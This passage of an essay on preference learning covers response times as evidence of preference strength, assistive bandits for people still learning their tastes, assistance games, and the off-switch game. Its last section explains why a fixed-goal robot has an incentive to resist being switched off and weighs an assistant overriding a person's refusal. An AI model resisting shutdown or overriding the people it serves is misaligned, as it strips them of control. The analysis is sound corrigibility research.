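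The solution is to correct each observed choice by the gap between the observed and predicted times, multiplied by a rough first guess at the strength of preference. This cancels most of the error from mispredicting the time. Suppose *v* and *a* are both 1, so the true strength is 1 and the mean choice and mean time are both 0.762. If the program overestimates the mean time by 10 percent and divides the mean choice by it, it gets a strength of 0.91, which is 9 percent too low. With the correction and a first guess of 0.9, it gets 0.991, an error of less than 1 percent, even though the time estimate and the first guess were each off by 10 percent.

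Sawarni and colleagues tested this method against a choice-only one on 2,000 simulated comparisons. Using response times reduced the squared error in the estimated rewards by 29 percent when *a* was 0.5 and by 50 percent when *a* was 2.5, but the reward lost by picking the worse option fell by only 15 and 18 percent. In these simulations, response times helped more with estimating how much better one option was than with identifying the better option. That difference would matter to Robbie if he had to choose between a small chance of a dish Harriet loves and a certainty of one she merely likes.

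The method also beat the alternatives on Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of computer-generated pictures. However, this test used a scoring model in place of people's preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times. The method also assumes that everyone shares one reward function, apart from differences that the recorded features capture.

### A test on real annotators

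The diffusion model relies on exact assumptions about response times, which may not hold for a tired annotator on a slow computer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, within a group of similar decisions, faster ones tend to reflect stronger preferences. Suppose one annotator makes three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. The method trains a model to give the chosen answer a higher utility than the rejected one in every comparison, with the largest gap in the fastest comparison and the smallest in the slowest. It does not assume that a decision made in half the time reflects a preference twice as strong, and it never compares one annotator's times with another's.

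Kaufmann and colleagues first tried this on simulated data, with 50 comparisons for training and 200 for testing. They divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the response times in each group by a random factor to simulate five annotators working at different speeds. The table gives the percentage of test choices each method predicted correctly, averaged over 100 runs.

| How the simulation produced choices and times | Choices only | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with all groups pooled |
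|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7 | 82.1 | 73.3 |
| Noisy choices and times, generated separately | 76.9 | 80.8 | 71.0 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

ResponseRank needed only 61 to 83 percent of the data to match the choice-only method. The gain was smallest in the drift-diffusion simulation, where times are noisiest. The last column matters most for Robbie. When the program compared times across annotators who worked at different speeds, it did worse than if it had ignored the times altogether. (The paper's text describes the pooled version as slightly better than the choice-only method, but its own tables show the opposite.)

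The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. The response times, which came from real people, did not help even when the researchers grouped the comparisons by annotator and by length of text. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' task was the reason. The recorded times included choosing an answer, saying how strong the preference was, rating the answers in several categories and justifying the ratings.

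Other signs of strength did better. Four people judged each comparison in MultiPref, and when the researchers ranked comparisons by how much the four agreed, the trained model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a separate test. Using the annotators' own ratings of their preferences as "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Robbie can't use agreement between annotators, though, because Harriet is the only person judging.

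Response times may be easier to use in a simpler task. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to compare mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. Their model has one number for how slow a person generally is and another for how much faster she chooses when her preference is stronger. It also treats the time she spends looking at a feature, such as the price, as a sign of how much that feature matters to her. They report that models with all of this information matched people's preferences better than models without it. The sample was small, and few people have an eye tracker at home.

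### Other reasons for a delay

A clock measures how long Harriet took, and only part of that may reflect how close the options are. Five other causes are common.

Someone who chooses slowly may be cautious. In the food-gamble data, Li and colleagues estimated caution, *a*, at 0.715 for the least cautious person and 2.467 for the most. If both had a preference of strength 1, the first would take 0.44 seconds on average to choose and the second 2.43. An observer who ignored caution would think the second person had only a weak preference.

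Robbie can separate caution from weak preference if he sees the same choice many times, because a cautious person is slow but also consistent. If *p* is the share of occasions on which she picks her preferred option, then *v* is the square root of

(mean choice ÷ mean time) × ½ ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

For someone who picks one option 95.3 percent of the time, with a mean response time of 1.36, the formula gives 0.67 × 1.5 = 1, and the square root, the estimated strength of preference, is also 1. But the formula fails if she always picks the same option, as people with strong preferences do. It also requires a long record of choices, and Harriet may refuse green eggs and ham only once.

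Reading and looking take time too. In the same data, this part took between 0.2 and 1.9 seconds, depending on the person. Researchers often treat it as a constant, which is reasonable for pictures of snacks. Sawarni and colleagues note that with text it may depend on what the person has to read. If Robbie describes one dish in three words and another in thirty, he should expect a longer pause after the second, regardless of how much Harriet likes it.

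Distraction can lengthen a response time by any amount. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since crowdworkers do not always pay attention, and suggest using eye tracking to discard unreliable times. Robbie could use a simpler check, such as whether Harriet was on the phone when he asked her.

Tact is harder to detect because it delays some answers and not others. Suppose Harriet strongly dislikes a familiar dish, with *v* at 2 in favour of refusing, and decides in 0.75 units of time. She then spends another 1.5 looking for a kind way to refuse the cook. Her total of 2.25 is the mean time of someone with no preference. Robbie would estimate the strength of her preference at 0.66 instead of 2 if he used the ratio of mean choice to mean time across many such refusals. He could not fix this by subtracting a constant from all her times, because she adds no such delay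 when she says yes.

People also decide more slowly when the stakes are high, which the model represents as a higher *a*. If Harriet raises hers from 1.5 to 6 for a decision about surgery, she takes 3 units of time on average to choose, even with a preference of strength 2. That is longer than she would need to choose between two breakfasts she likes equally, so a doctor would be wrong to take her delay as a sign of indifference.

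### A chooser who does not know her own utilities

Even with all these complications, we have still assumed that Harriet has a preference of strength *v* and needs time only to act on it. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) drop this assumption in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*. In their model, the chooser does not know how much she would value either option. She starts with a probability distribution over each value, and every moment of thought takes a little effort and gives her a noisy signal about both values. She stops when more thought is no longer worth the effort.

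In this model the barriers move closer together over time. If Harriet has thought for a while and neither option seems clearly better, she has reason to believe they are close in value, so choosing the worse one would matter little. She then decides on weaker evidence. Her slow decisions are therefore less accurate on average than her fast ones, whereas with fixed barriers and a fixed *v* they would be equally accurate.

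So far this agrees with the usual interpretation of a pause and with McElfresh and colleagues' finding that many people flip a coin because they value the options nearly equally. But how long she thinks also depends on how uncertain she was to begin with and whether thinking can reduce that uncertainty. A simplified version of the model shows how much these two factors matter.

Eating green eggs and ham has an expected utility of −1.2 for both the pessimistic and the squeamish Harriet, but the pessimistic one sees a 20 percent chance of a meal worth 10, and the squeamish one a 50 percent chance. Finding out beforehand whether she would like the dish would therefore be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the pessimistic Harriet and 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the squeamish one.

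Suppose that each moment of thought lowers Harriet's utility by 0.5 and has a 20 percent chance of settling the question, perhaps because she remembers a similar dish. For the pessimistic Harriet, a moment's thought has an expected gain of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 she would lose, so she refuses at once. For the squeamish Harriet, the expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so she keeps thinking until she has an answer, which takes five moments on average. A third Harriet is certain that eating the dish would be exactly as good as leaving it alone, so she has nothing to gain from thinking and also answers at once.

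If Robbie assumed that a long pause means near-indifference, he would conclude that the squeamish Harriet was closer to indifference than the pessimistic one, though the dish has the same expected utility for both. He would also infer that the third Harriet has a strong preference, when she is the only one who is indifferent. The squeamish Harriet pauses because she has a lot to gain from knowing the answer.

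Thinking may not help Harriet much with a dish she has never tried. If each moment of thought had only a 5 percent chance of settling the question, the squeamish Harriet would expect to gain 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 from it, which is too little to make thinking worthwhile, so she too would refuse at once. If Paul is right that people cannot imagine a truly new experience, the chance is lower still. Harriet may therefore refuse an untried dish quickly because she has nothing to go on, rather than because she feels strongly about it.

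Even with a perfect measurement of *v*, Robbie would not know whether she would like green eggs and ham, because her *v* for a dish she has never tried reflects only what she expects, while her *v* for pancakes reflects what she has learned by eating them. The food experiments mostly avoid this problem by using ordinary snacks, and in two of the three datasets participants rated the foods before they chose.

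### What Robbie must know before he reads a pause

He needs the answers to several questions about Harriet:

- Has she tried both options? If not, her time reflects her expectations and her uncertainty as well as her taste.
- How long does she usually take over choices of this kind? Five seconds is a long time for one person and normal for another.
- What else was she doing in that time, such as reading a description, listening to the radio or choosing her words?
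- How much does she think depends on the answer?
- Does she know that he is timing her? If she notices that he asks again whenever she hesitates, she may learn to refuse quickly.

Suppose Robbie has served her breakfast for a year. She accepts pancakes in about a second, takes about a second and a half to refuse kippers, which she hates, and takes four seconds to choose between her two favourite jams. If she now takes four seconds to choose between porridge and toast, both of which she knows well, he can fairly conclude that she has no strong preference between them. He should still check this against her choices on other mornings, since single response times vary so much.

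If she takes four seconds to refuse green eggs and ham, he has no comparable response times to judge that against. She may think there is a real chance she would enjoy them, or she may be wondering how to refuse politely.

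## Assisting a person who is still learning her own tastes

Harriet's pause over green eggs and ham is hard to interpret because she does not know whether she would like them. She can find out over many breakfasts, and Robbie can watch. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies how he should help her while she learns. Russell cites its model, among others, in defence of his approach.

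The multi-armed bandit takes its name from slot machines. A player faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and plays one each round. She can learn a machine's rate only by playing it, so she has to balance trying new machines against returning to the one that has paid best. For Harriet, the machines are dishes and the payout is how good the meal is.

The assistive version divides the player's job between two people. Each round has three steps:

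1. Harriet asks for a dish, based on the meals she has had so far.
2. Robbie hears the request and serves either that dish or another one.
3. Harriet eats the meal and finds out how good it is. Robbie does not.

Both of them want Harriet to eat as well as possible. The usual measure of failure is regret, the difference between what she would have got by eating her best dish every time and what she got. A strategy is consistent if the average regret per round shrinks to zero, so that she ends up eating her best dish almost every time.

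Unlike in the basic assistance game, neither Harriet nor Robbie knows her preferences at the start. She gets one piece of evidence about them from each meal, and Robbie sees only her requests. He still has a lot of power, because he may override any request and she always eats what he serves.

### Tea or coffee

The paper grew out of its first author's undergraduate thesis, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017), which gives a simple example of what goes wrong when an assistant copies someone too early. Every morning Harriet drinks either tea or coffee. One is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and at first neither she nor Robbie knows which. She loses 0.1 when she makes the drink herself, so Robbie can help by making it before she wakes up.

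If Harriet already knows her taste, Robbie should wait a day, see what she makes, and make the same drink from then on. But if she does not know, her first choice is a guess. With this plan Robbie would repeat that guess forever, and she would get 0.5 a day on average. Without his help she would know her taste after one drink and get 0.9 a day. The best plan is for Robbie to make either drink on the first day, let Harriet make her own on the second, and copy her from the third. She then gets 1 a day.

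Over 15 days, the expected totals are 7.4 if Robbie copies her first choice, 13.0 if he does nothing, and 14.4 if he lets her taste something before he watches. Copying the first choice suits a person who already knows what she likes, but it is much worse than no help for someone who is still finding out.

In a second version, making drinks takes no effort, but Harriet is a pessimist who expects both drinks to be worth −1. Whichever she tries first is better than she expected, so she never tries the other, and half the time she keeps choosing the drink worth 0. Robbie can fix this by making her each drink once. He helps only by getting her to try the drink she would have skipped, since there is no work to save her. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig model this kind of lasting mistake.

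### Beliefs about beliefs

To help in this way, Robbie needs one set of probabilities for what Harriet would enjoy and another for what she currently believes she would enjoy. Suppose he serves green eggs and ham once, and she asks for porridge on the next three mornings. She may have disliked the dish itself, or he may have overcooked the eggs that day. If one bad plate has convinced her that she dislikes the dish, a second plate could change her mind, but if she has already eaten it twenty times, another plate will teach her very little.

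In CIRL these coincide, and Chan treats that game as the special case in which Harriet's first taste tells her everything.

Chan shows that if Harriet chooses by a fixed rule that Robbie knows, Robbie's task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the planner cannot see the whole state. The number of states is the number of situations in the world, times the number of possible tastes, times the number of states Harriet's memory can be in. If she remembers only whether her last meal was good, her memory has two states. If she keeps a tally for each of four dishes and has eaten each one twelve times, Robbie knows what he served but not how many plates of each were good. Each tally could be anything from 0 to 12, so there are 13⁴ = 28,561 possibilities. Finding the best pair of strategies, with no rule fixed in advance, is even harder and takes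 doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### Why Robbie must let her learn

To see how much of the difficulty comes from learning, suppose first that Harriet already knows her tastes and asks for her better dish 90 percent of the time. Robbie can serve whichever dish she has asked for most often so far. If the better dish is good on 80 percent of mornings and the other on 40 percent, Chan and colleagues prove a bound that implies she loses at most one good breakfast in total, in expectation, however many years this goes on.

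No such guarantee is possible if Harriet is still learning. She and Robbie together can never know more about her meals than a single player who sees every result. Even for that player, any strategy has some cases in which regret keeps growing at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Worse, serving her most frequent request can now go wrong permanently. Suppose Harriet knows that porridge is good on half of all mornings. She has never eaten green eggs and ham, which would be good on 80 percent. She always asks for the dish with the better average so far, and she begins with the green eggs. If the first plate is bad, which has a 20 percent chance of happening, her average for the dish is zero, and she asks for porridge the next day. Each dish has now been requested once, and Robbie breaks ties by following her latest request, so he serves porridge. She learns nothing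 more about the eggs and asks for porridge every day from then on, which gives her an average of 0.3 fewer good breakfasts per day than the eggs would.

This error perpetuates itself, whereas random mistakes would average out over time. Harriet asks for porridge because she has too little evidence about the eggs, and Robbie treats her requests as proof that she has enough.

Chan and colleagues prove that Robbie still has a strategy that makes the pair consistent if, on most mornings, she asks for the dish with the best average so far. He serves each dish on certain fixed mornings, whatever she asks for, and makes those mornings rarer and rarer. For example, he could serve green eggs on mornings 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and porridge on mornings 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on. On the remaining mornings, he serves the dish she has requested most often. She eventually eats each dish often enough to know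 how good it is, while the fixed mornings make up a shrinking share of all mornings (19 of the first 1,000).

This result concerns the very long run. On that schedule, Harriet is guaranteed only ten plates of green eggs in the first thousand mornings, so if she was wrong about them, she could take a long time to find out. Robbie's strategy also depends on her eating them on days when she asked for something else.

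### A two-dish example

Suppose Harriet bases each choice only on her last meal. If it was good, she asks for the same dish again, and if it was bad, she asks for the other one. This rule is known as "win-stay-lose-shift". If green eggs are good on 80 percent of mornings and porridge on 40 percent, then without help she eats eggs on three quarters of mornings in the long run, and 70 percent of her meals are good. Eating only eggs would raise that to 80 percent. The gap never closes, because she drops the eggs after every bad plate.

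Her rule is much more useful to Robbie than it is to her, because each request tells him how the previous meal went.

| Morning | Harriet asks for | Robbie serves | Harriet's meal | What Robbie learns from her next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Porridge | Porridge | Bad | She asks for eggs, so the porridge was bad |
| Tuesday | Eggs | Eggs | Good | She asks for eggs again, so they were good |
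| Wednesday | Eggs | Eggs | Bad | She asks for porridge, so the eggs were bad |
| Thursday | Porridge | Eggs | Good | She asks for eggs, so they were good |

By Friday morning Robbie knows that two of the three plates of eggs were good and that the only bowl of porridge was bad. On Thursday he served eggs although she had asked for porridge, because he took her request as a report on Wednesday's breakfast. Since he knows every result, he can use the best strategy for a single player who sees the results directly. Chan and colleagues prove that with a win-stay-lose-shift partner and meals that are simply good or bad, the pair can match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit problem.

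Suppose Robbie thinks Harriet already knows her tastes. He sees that she asked for each dish twice from Monday to Thursday and concludes that she likes them about equally.

Robbie can make a larger mistake in the first two days. Suppose she chooses porridge at random for her first request, the bowl is good, and she asks for porridge again. If Robbie believes that she asks for her favourite nine times in ten, these two requests raise his probability that porridge is her favourite from 50 to 99 percent. But the first request was a random trial and gave no evidence of her tastes, and the second was evidence only that one bowl was good. If he began by treating every rate of good meals as equally likely for each dish, one good bowl should raise his probability that porridge is the better dish only to two thirds.

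### Training an assistant in simulation

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people. Each person had 50 rounds and four options. Each option had a fixed probability of giving a good result, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Five of the people learned as they went, each by a different strategy, and a sixth already knew which option was best.

For each strategy, the researchers trained an assistant, a neural network that carries information from one round to the next. A training program adjusted the network over many simulated games to improve the person's results. The program had access to the rewards, but the assistant's only inputs were the requests and what it had served. The table gives the average number of good results the assistant added over 50 rounds. A negative number means the person would have done better alone.

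| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant assumes the right strategy | Assistant assumes she mostly picks the best option so far | Assistant assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, but a random option 10 percent of the time (ε-greedy) | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
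| Options that might turn out very good, with some randomness (upper credible limit) | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| A near-optimal formula (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |
| Already knows the best option and usually picks it | 1.46 | 0.24 | 1.46 |

When the assistant had the right model of the learner, it helped all four learners who had room to improve. It slightly hurt the fifth, who used the Gittins index. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, since a perfect assistant would have left her alone. The assistant did harm in four of the five cases when it assumed that the learner already knew her tastes.

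The same assumption can also make inferences about a person's tastes less accurate. A program estimated the four success rates from a person's first five choices. When it wrongly assumed that she knew what she liked, its estimates for three of the five learners were worse than if it had ignored the choices.

Assuming the wrong kind of learner was usually better than assuming no learning at all, but the ε-greedy person was worse off under every assumption except the correct one. The most robust assumption was that a person mostly picks the best option so far, which helped all four learners who could be helped. It would be a reasonable default for Robbie if Harriet learned in one of these ways. However, the people in the experiment were simulated, and Chan and colleagues call studying how people actually learn an important next step.

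In another version, the assistant had to decide in each round whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose. It learned to first pick options for the person so that she could find out how good they were, then watch what she chose, and finally pick what seemed to be her best option for the remaining rounds. An assistant trained with a person who already knew her tastes skipped the first phase.

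### Why a better learner can be harder to help

Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy for someone on her own. The simulated person who used it without help lost about 7.25 good results over 50 rounds (calculated from the table). With the right assistant she lost 3.5, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted strategy.

In Chan's thesis, the learner who did worst of three alone did best with an assistant. In each of 15 rounds, the assistant could either pick an option or let the person pick. Alone, the win-stay-lose-shift person averaged 8.48 good results, the ε-greedy person 9.19, and the person using Thompson sampling 9.24. With an assistant trained for each of them, the averages were 9.94, 9.42 and 9.38. The win-stay-lose-shift person still did not overtake the strongest learners in the thesis, who were at or near the maximum of 10.25 even without an assistant.

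Harriet's choices tell Robbie less about her experiences when she learns sensibly. If she has enjoyed green eggs nine times and then has a bad plate, she should still order them again, so Robbie can't tell from her order that the tenth plate was bad. If she overreacted to every meal, she would make worse choices, but Robbie could infer from them whether she had enjoyed each one.

Chan and colleagues use information theory to set a lower limit on how much information Robbie needs. Suppose there are sixteen dishes, each equally likely to be her best, and Robbie may serve the wrong one at most 10 percent of the time. Her requests must then carry at least 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits of information about which dish is best, and one yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. (With only two dishes, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no useful limit.) Across a dozen simulated strategies, a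 person's regret with an assistant tended to be lower when her first five choices revealed more about her best option (correlation −0.82).

In the extreme case, Harriet could use her requests purely as a code, naming the first dish on the menu after a good meal and the second after a bad one, whatever she felt like eating. Robbie would do just as well. This shows how artificial the finding is, since a real Harriet could tell him that the eggs were good. The finding also depends on Robbie being able to override her. If he has to serve what she asks for, every signal of this kind uses up a breakfast, and win-stay-lose-shift loses some of its advantage.

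### Learning from changes in behaviour

An observer who wants to infer a person's preferences but not help her faces part of the same problem. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that someone who is still learning can reveal more about her preferences than someone who has finished learning.

In the simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and another usually produces a banana. Suppose the results become so unreliable that each action produces each fruit half the time. A person who knows this has no reason to favour one action, so an observer can't tell from her choices which fruit she likes. A learner who gets an apple tends to repeat the action if she enjoys the fruit and to try the other action if she doesn't. Because she wrongly thinks the action made a difference, an observer who sees both the fruit and her next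 move can work out which fruit she prefers.

Giles and Chan also simulated a person moving around a small grid with two prizes, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4 to her. There were 25 possible sets of preferences, so a blind guess had a 4 percent chance of being right. After 181 attempts, an observer who wrongly assumed that she already knew her preferences assigned the correct set a probability barely above 4 percent. Her earliest attempts misled him most. An observer who knew that she was learning, but was wrong about how she updated her estimates, usually did much better. In one case, he assigned the correct set a probability of at least 20 percent over most of the range of errors tested.

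In the grid, learners revealed more than experienced people when both made many random errors, and less when both chose reliably. Giles and Chan explain that an experienced person's choices repeatedly provide good evidence about the best course of action, while a learner's choices provide weaker evidence about many things, because each change in her behaviour is a reaction to what she has just experienced. Harriet's reaction to a bad kipper gives Robbie evidence about kippers that Robbie would never get from watching her order pancakes every day.

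Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask how much an observer can learn in principle. One of their examples is a film recommender whose user is still finding out which genres she likes. They first assume only that her average regret shrinks to zero. An observer can then identify her best option almost as well as she can by predicting that it is whatever she chose last. But no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much she likes the other options. If Harriet settles on pancakes, Robbie knows what to serve, but if the flour runs out, he may not know whether she likes porridge nearly as much or finds it revolting.

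An assistant can learn more about a person's tastes if she never settles completely on particular dishes. Suppose she keeps choosing every dish now and then, her probability of choosing a dish rises by a known formula with how good she thinks it is, and her opinions become accurate over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then recover the relative values of all the dishes from how often she chooses each one. Relying on this for a real person would be risky, because she may order kippers on Fridays for reasons the formula leaves out.

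### Where this work stands

Most research on assistance games still assumes that the person knows what she wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained the most ambitious system so far, AssistanceZero, to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant isn't told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures its partner has in mind. When she outlines the foundations, it digs them out, and if she removes a block from a wall that is too high, it lowers the rest of the wall.

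With a simulated partner, the assistant raised the share of the house that was completed from about 71 to 80 percent and cut the partner's building actions from 200 to 158. It also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. But in the model, the partner's corrections are so informative because she can see the finished design from the start. Someone who has never lived in a house with high ceilings may not know whether to remove the block.

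Two papers from July 2026 keep the same assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a person's preference can change from round to round, but she always observes the current one before she acts. The assistant sees the reward after each round, so what each of them knows is almost the reverse of the assistive bandit. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient methods for the pair to learn to reach about 63 percent of the best possible reward. They also show that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, under a standard assumption in computer science.

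*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot who build a shape out of blocks. One possible shape requires the next block to go at the side, and the other allows it at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it only a 20 percent chance. When she puts her block at the side, ordinary inference raises this only to one third, and the robot builds the wrong shape. A robot that expects her to choose moves that show it what she wants would treat the side block as decisive evidence for the first shape. This works well when the person has a goal to communicate. But if Robbie treated Harriet's first order of green eggs as such a signal, he would mistake her curiosity for a settled taste.

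*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models a person whose values are fixed but who may struggle to judge a proposal, as a programmer might if an assistant rewrote half of her code at once. The further a proposal departs from what she already has, the more it must improve on it before she is likely to accept. A rejection can therefore mean that the proposal was bad or that it was too much work to check.

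The assistant learns most about how much this effort matters to her by proposing something she will probably reject. In an illustrative example from Zhu and colleagues, she would accept the most informative proposal only about 17 percent of the time. They tested the idea only in simulations, and an assistant that made such proposals too often would be tiresome.

Chan has since reviewed the bandit paper critically in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan considers its main result to be the proof that an assistant who ignores a person's learning can stop her from ever discovering what she likes. The paper presents as surprising the finding that a worse learner can be easier to help, but Chan now finds this fairly obvious. Chan also worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and thinks a small application to real human data would have been more valuable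 than several of the theorems. The paper also doesn't explain how to build human learning into a practical algorithm, because its assistants were trained by trial and error.

Chan thinks essentially nobody in AI safety has built on the work, mainly because assistance games never caught on. In Chan's view, these games were too hard to apply to large systems and did not yield much as theory either. By 2022, developers usually trained language models in a cruder way, fitting a model to people's stated preferences and then training the language model against it. No person acts alongside the machine in that process, and the method does not explicitly account for people who are unsure what they want.

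Recent work weakens parts of this verdict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the bandit paper as the closest work to their own, though they study inference and leave out assistance. AssistanceZero can solve assistance games far larger than the early examples, at least in Minecraft. Neither resolves Chan's more specific objection that it is hard to model how a person learns. The simulations suggest that this difficulty matters a great deal, since an assistant with the wrong model was often worse than no assistant.

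The argument against copying someone too early doesn't depend on such a model. A music service that fills a new listener's queue with songs like her first three makes the same error as Robbie making tea forever, and we can see this without knowing exactly how she forms her tastes. This argument is the most durable part of the work, and it implies that Robbie should make sure Harriet has had a fair chance to try her options before he treats her choices as settled.

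The model offers less guidance on how Robbie should do that. It assumes that Harriet is as likely to enjoy the tenth plate of a dish as the first, so it leaves out acquired tastes and boredom. It also assumes that she eats whatever Robbie serves, but a real person can refuse the green eggs and ham before he learns anything.

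## Serving, deferring, asking or offering a trial

When Harriet turns down green eggs and ham, Robbie can serve the dish anyway, say no more about it, tell her what he knows and ask again, or offer her a bite. A well-known argument from the off-switch game favours leaving the decision to her, but the game assumes that she knows what she wants.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a robot would prefer to leave the switch alone. In their game, Robbie is considering one action but does not know its utility for Harriet, *U*. He has three choices:

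- He can act at once, and Harriet gets *U*.
- He can switch himself off, and she gets 0.
- He can tell her his plan and wait. If she approves, he goes ahead and she gets *U*. If she switches him off, she gets 0.

Russell's illustration (p. 198) is a hotel booking. Robbie thinks that an expensive hotel could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to Harriet, with every value equally likely. Booking it is worth 10 on average, which is better than doing nothing. But if he asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she would like the hotel and approve, and in those cases it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Deferring to her is therefore worth

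0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings she prevents, which have a 40 percent chance of happening and would lose her 20 on average. In general, deferring beats acting by the probability that the action is bad for her times the average harm if it is. It beats doing nothing by the probability that the action is good for her times the average benefit if it is. Neither amount can be negative, so Robbie never does worse by deferring, and he does strictly better if he thinks the action could be either good or bad.

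Deferring is still better when he is confident, though he gains much less from it. If he thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and +90, booking it is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

The argument assumes that Robbie cares only about Harriet's utility, that asking her does not itself lower that utility, and that his question does not change what she wants. Above all, it assumes that she approves the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if she instead approves or refuses at random, Robbie never does better by deferring than by picking the better of acting and doing nothing, because her answer carries no information about *U*. They also give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

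They do allow for a person who makes mistakes. Her probability of approving a plan is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 2, she approves a plan worth 10 to her 99 percent of the time and a plan worth 0.5 only 56 percent of the time, so she makes most of her mistakes where little is at stake. Harriet's mistake about green eggs and ham is different because she has never tasted them, so she might refuse them every time, however much she would love them.

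### When her veto does not track her taste

This example uses the values from the earlier comparison of a bite and a whole meal. The meal is worth +10 to Harriet if she likes it and −6 if she does not, and a bite is worth +1 or −0.6. She puts her chance of liking the dish at 0.3. Robbie has records of thousands of people with similar tastes and puts it at 0.8, which already takes her doubts into account. The table shows the value of each option based on his estimate.

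| What Robbie does | What Harriet does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Defers without comment | Refuses the meal | 0 |
| Serves the meal | Eats it | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 |
| Tells her his estimate and asks again | Believes him and eats it | 6.8 |
| Offers a bite | Takes it, and eats the meal if she likes the bite | 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 8.68 |

Deferring without comment comes last because Harriet expects the whole meal to be worth −1.2 and so would turn it down. If she knew her taste, she would approve the meal in the 80 percent of cases where she would enjoy it, and deferring would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. That is more than the value of serving the meal, as we would expect from the off-switch argument.

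A bite gives her the knowledge that the argument assumes she has. Once she has tasted the dish, her decision about the rest is worth 8, and the bite itself adds 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68. Robbie doesn't need to persuade her that he is right about her taste, because the bite is worth 2.88 by her own estimate. She therefore has reason to accept it even though she thinks she will probably dislike the dish.

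### How the ranking changes

A trial protects Harriet from Robbie's mistakes as well as her own. Robbie may be overconfident. If Harriet's estimate of 0.3 is correct, serving the meal is worth −1.2, and so is telling her his estimate, because he would be talking her into a meal she was right to refuse. Offering a bite is still worth 2.88, and it is better than saying nothing unless the true chance is below about 5 percent.

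A bite may also be impossible, perhaps because the restaurant sells only whole plates and she would have to finish hers. Serving and telling are then tied at 6.8. She doesn't have to believe Robbie completely. She will accept the meal if she raises her own estimate from 0.3 to just above 0.375, the point at which eating it becomes worthwhile. If she takes a weighted average of the two estimates, his needs a weight of only a little over 15 percent. If she gives it less than that, she refuses, and telling her has the same result as saying nothing.

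Asking may also annoy Harriet. Suppose that any further mention of the dish lowers her utility by 2 units. Serving the meal without a word is then worth 6.8, compared with 6.68 for offering a bite and 4.8 for telling her, but it comes out ahead only because the calculation includes the annoyance of a question and omits the annoyance of being served food she has just refused. If being served the food lowers her utility by even 0.2, offering a bite is best again.

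Because a suggestion is a burden to Harriet, her pauses can also help Robbie decide whether to make one. In the earlier example of informed and uninformed refusals, her chance of liking the dish was 0.36 after a hesitant refusal, which makes a bite worth about 3.6. After a prompt refusal, the chance was 0.16, which makes a bite worth about 1.3. If the burden of a suggestion is 2, he should make it only when she has hesitated.

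### Why Robbie should not simply serve the meal

When no bite is available and Harriet will not listen, the calculation gives 6.8 for serving the meal and 0 for leaving her alone, but it does not follow that Robbie should override her.

One reason is that Harriet may know something Robbie does not. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that she has an allergy, missing from Robbie's records, that would make the meal worth −100. Serving the meal is then worth 0.95 × 6.8 − 0.05 × 100 = 1.46. If he tells her his estimate and lets her decide, she refuses when she has the allergy, and the expected utility is 0.95 × 6.8 = 6.46. At a 10 percent chance of an allergy, serving the meal is worth −3.88 and letting her decide is worth 6.12. Harriet does not know how the dish tastes, but she knows about her allergies, her religion and her plans for the morning. Her veto still reflects those parts of her utility,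 so the off-switch argument applies to them as before.

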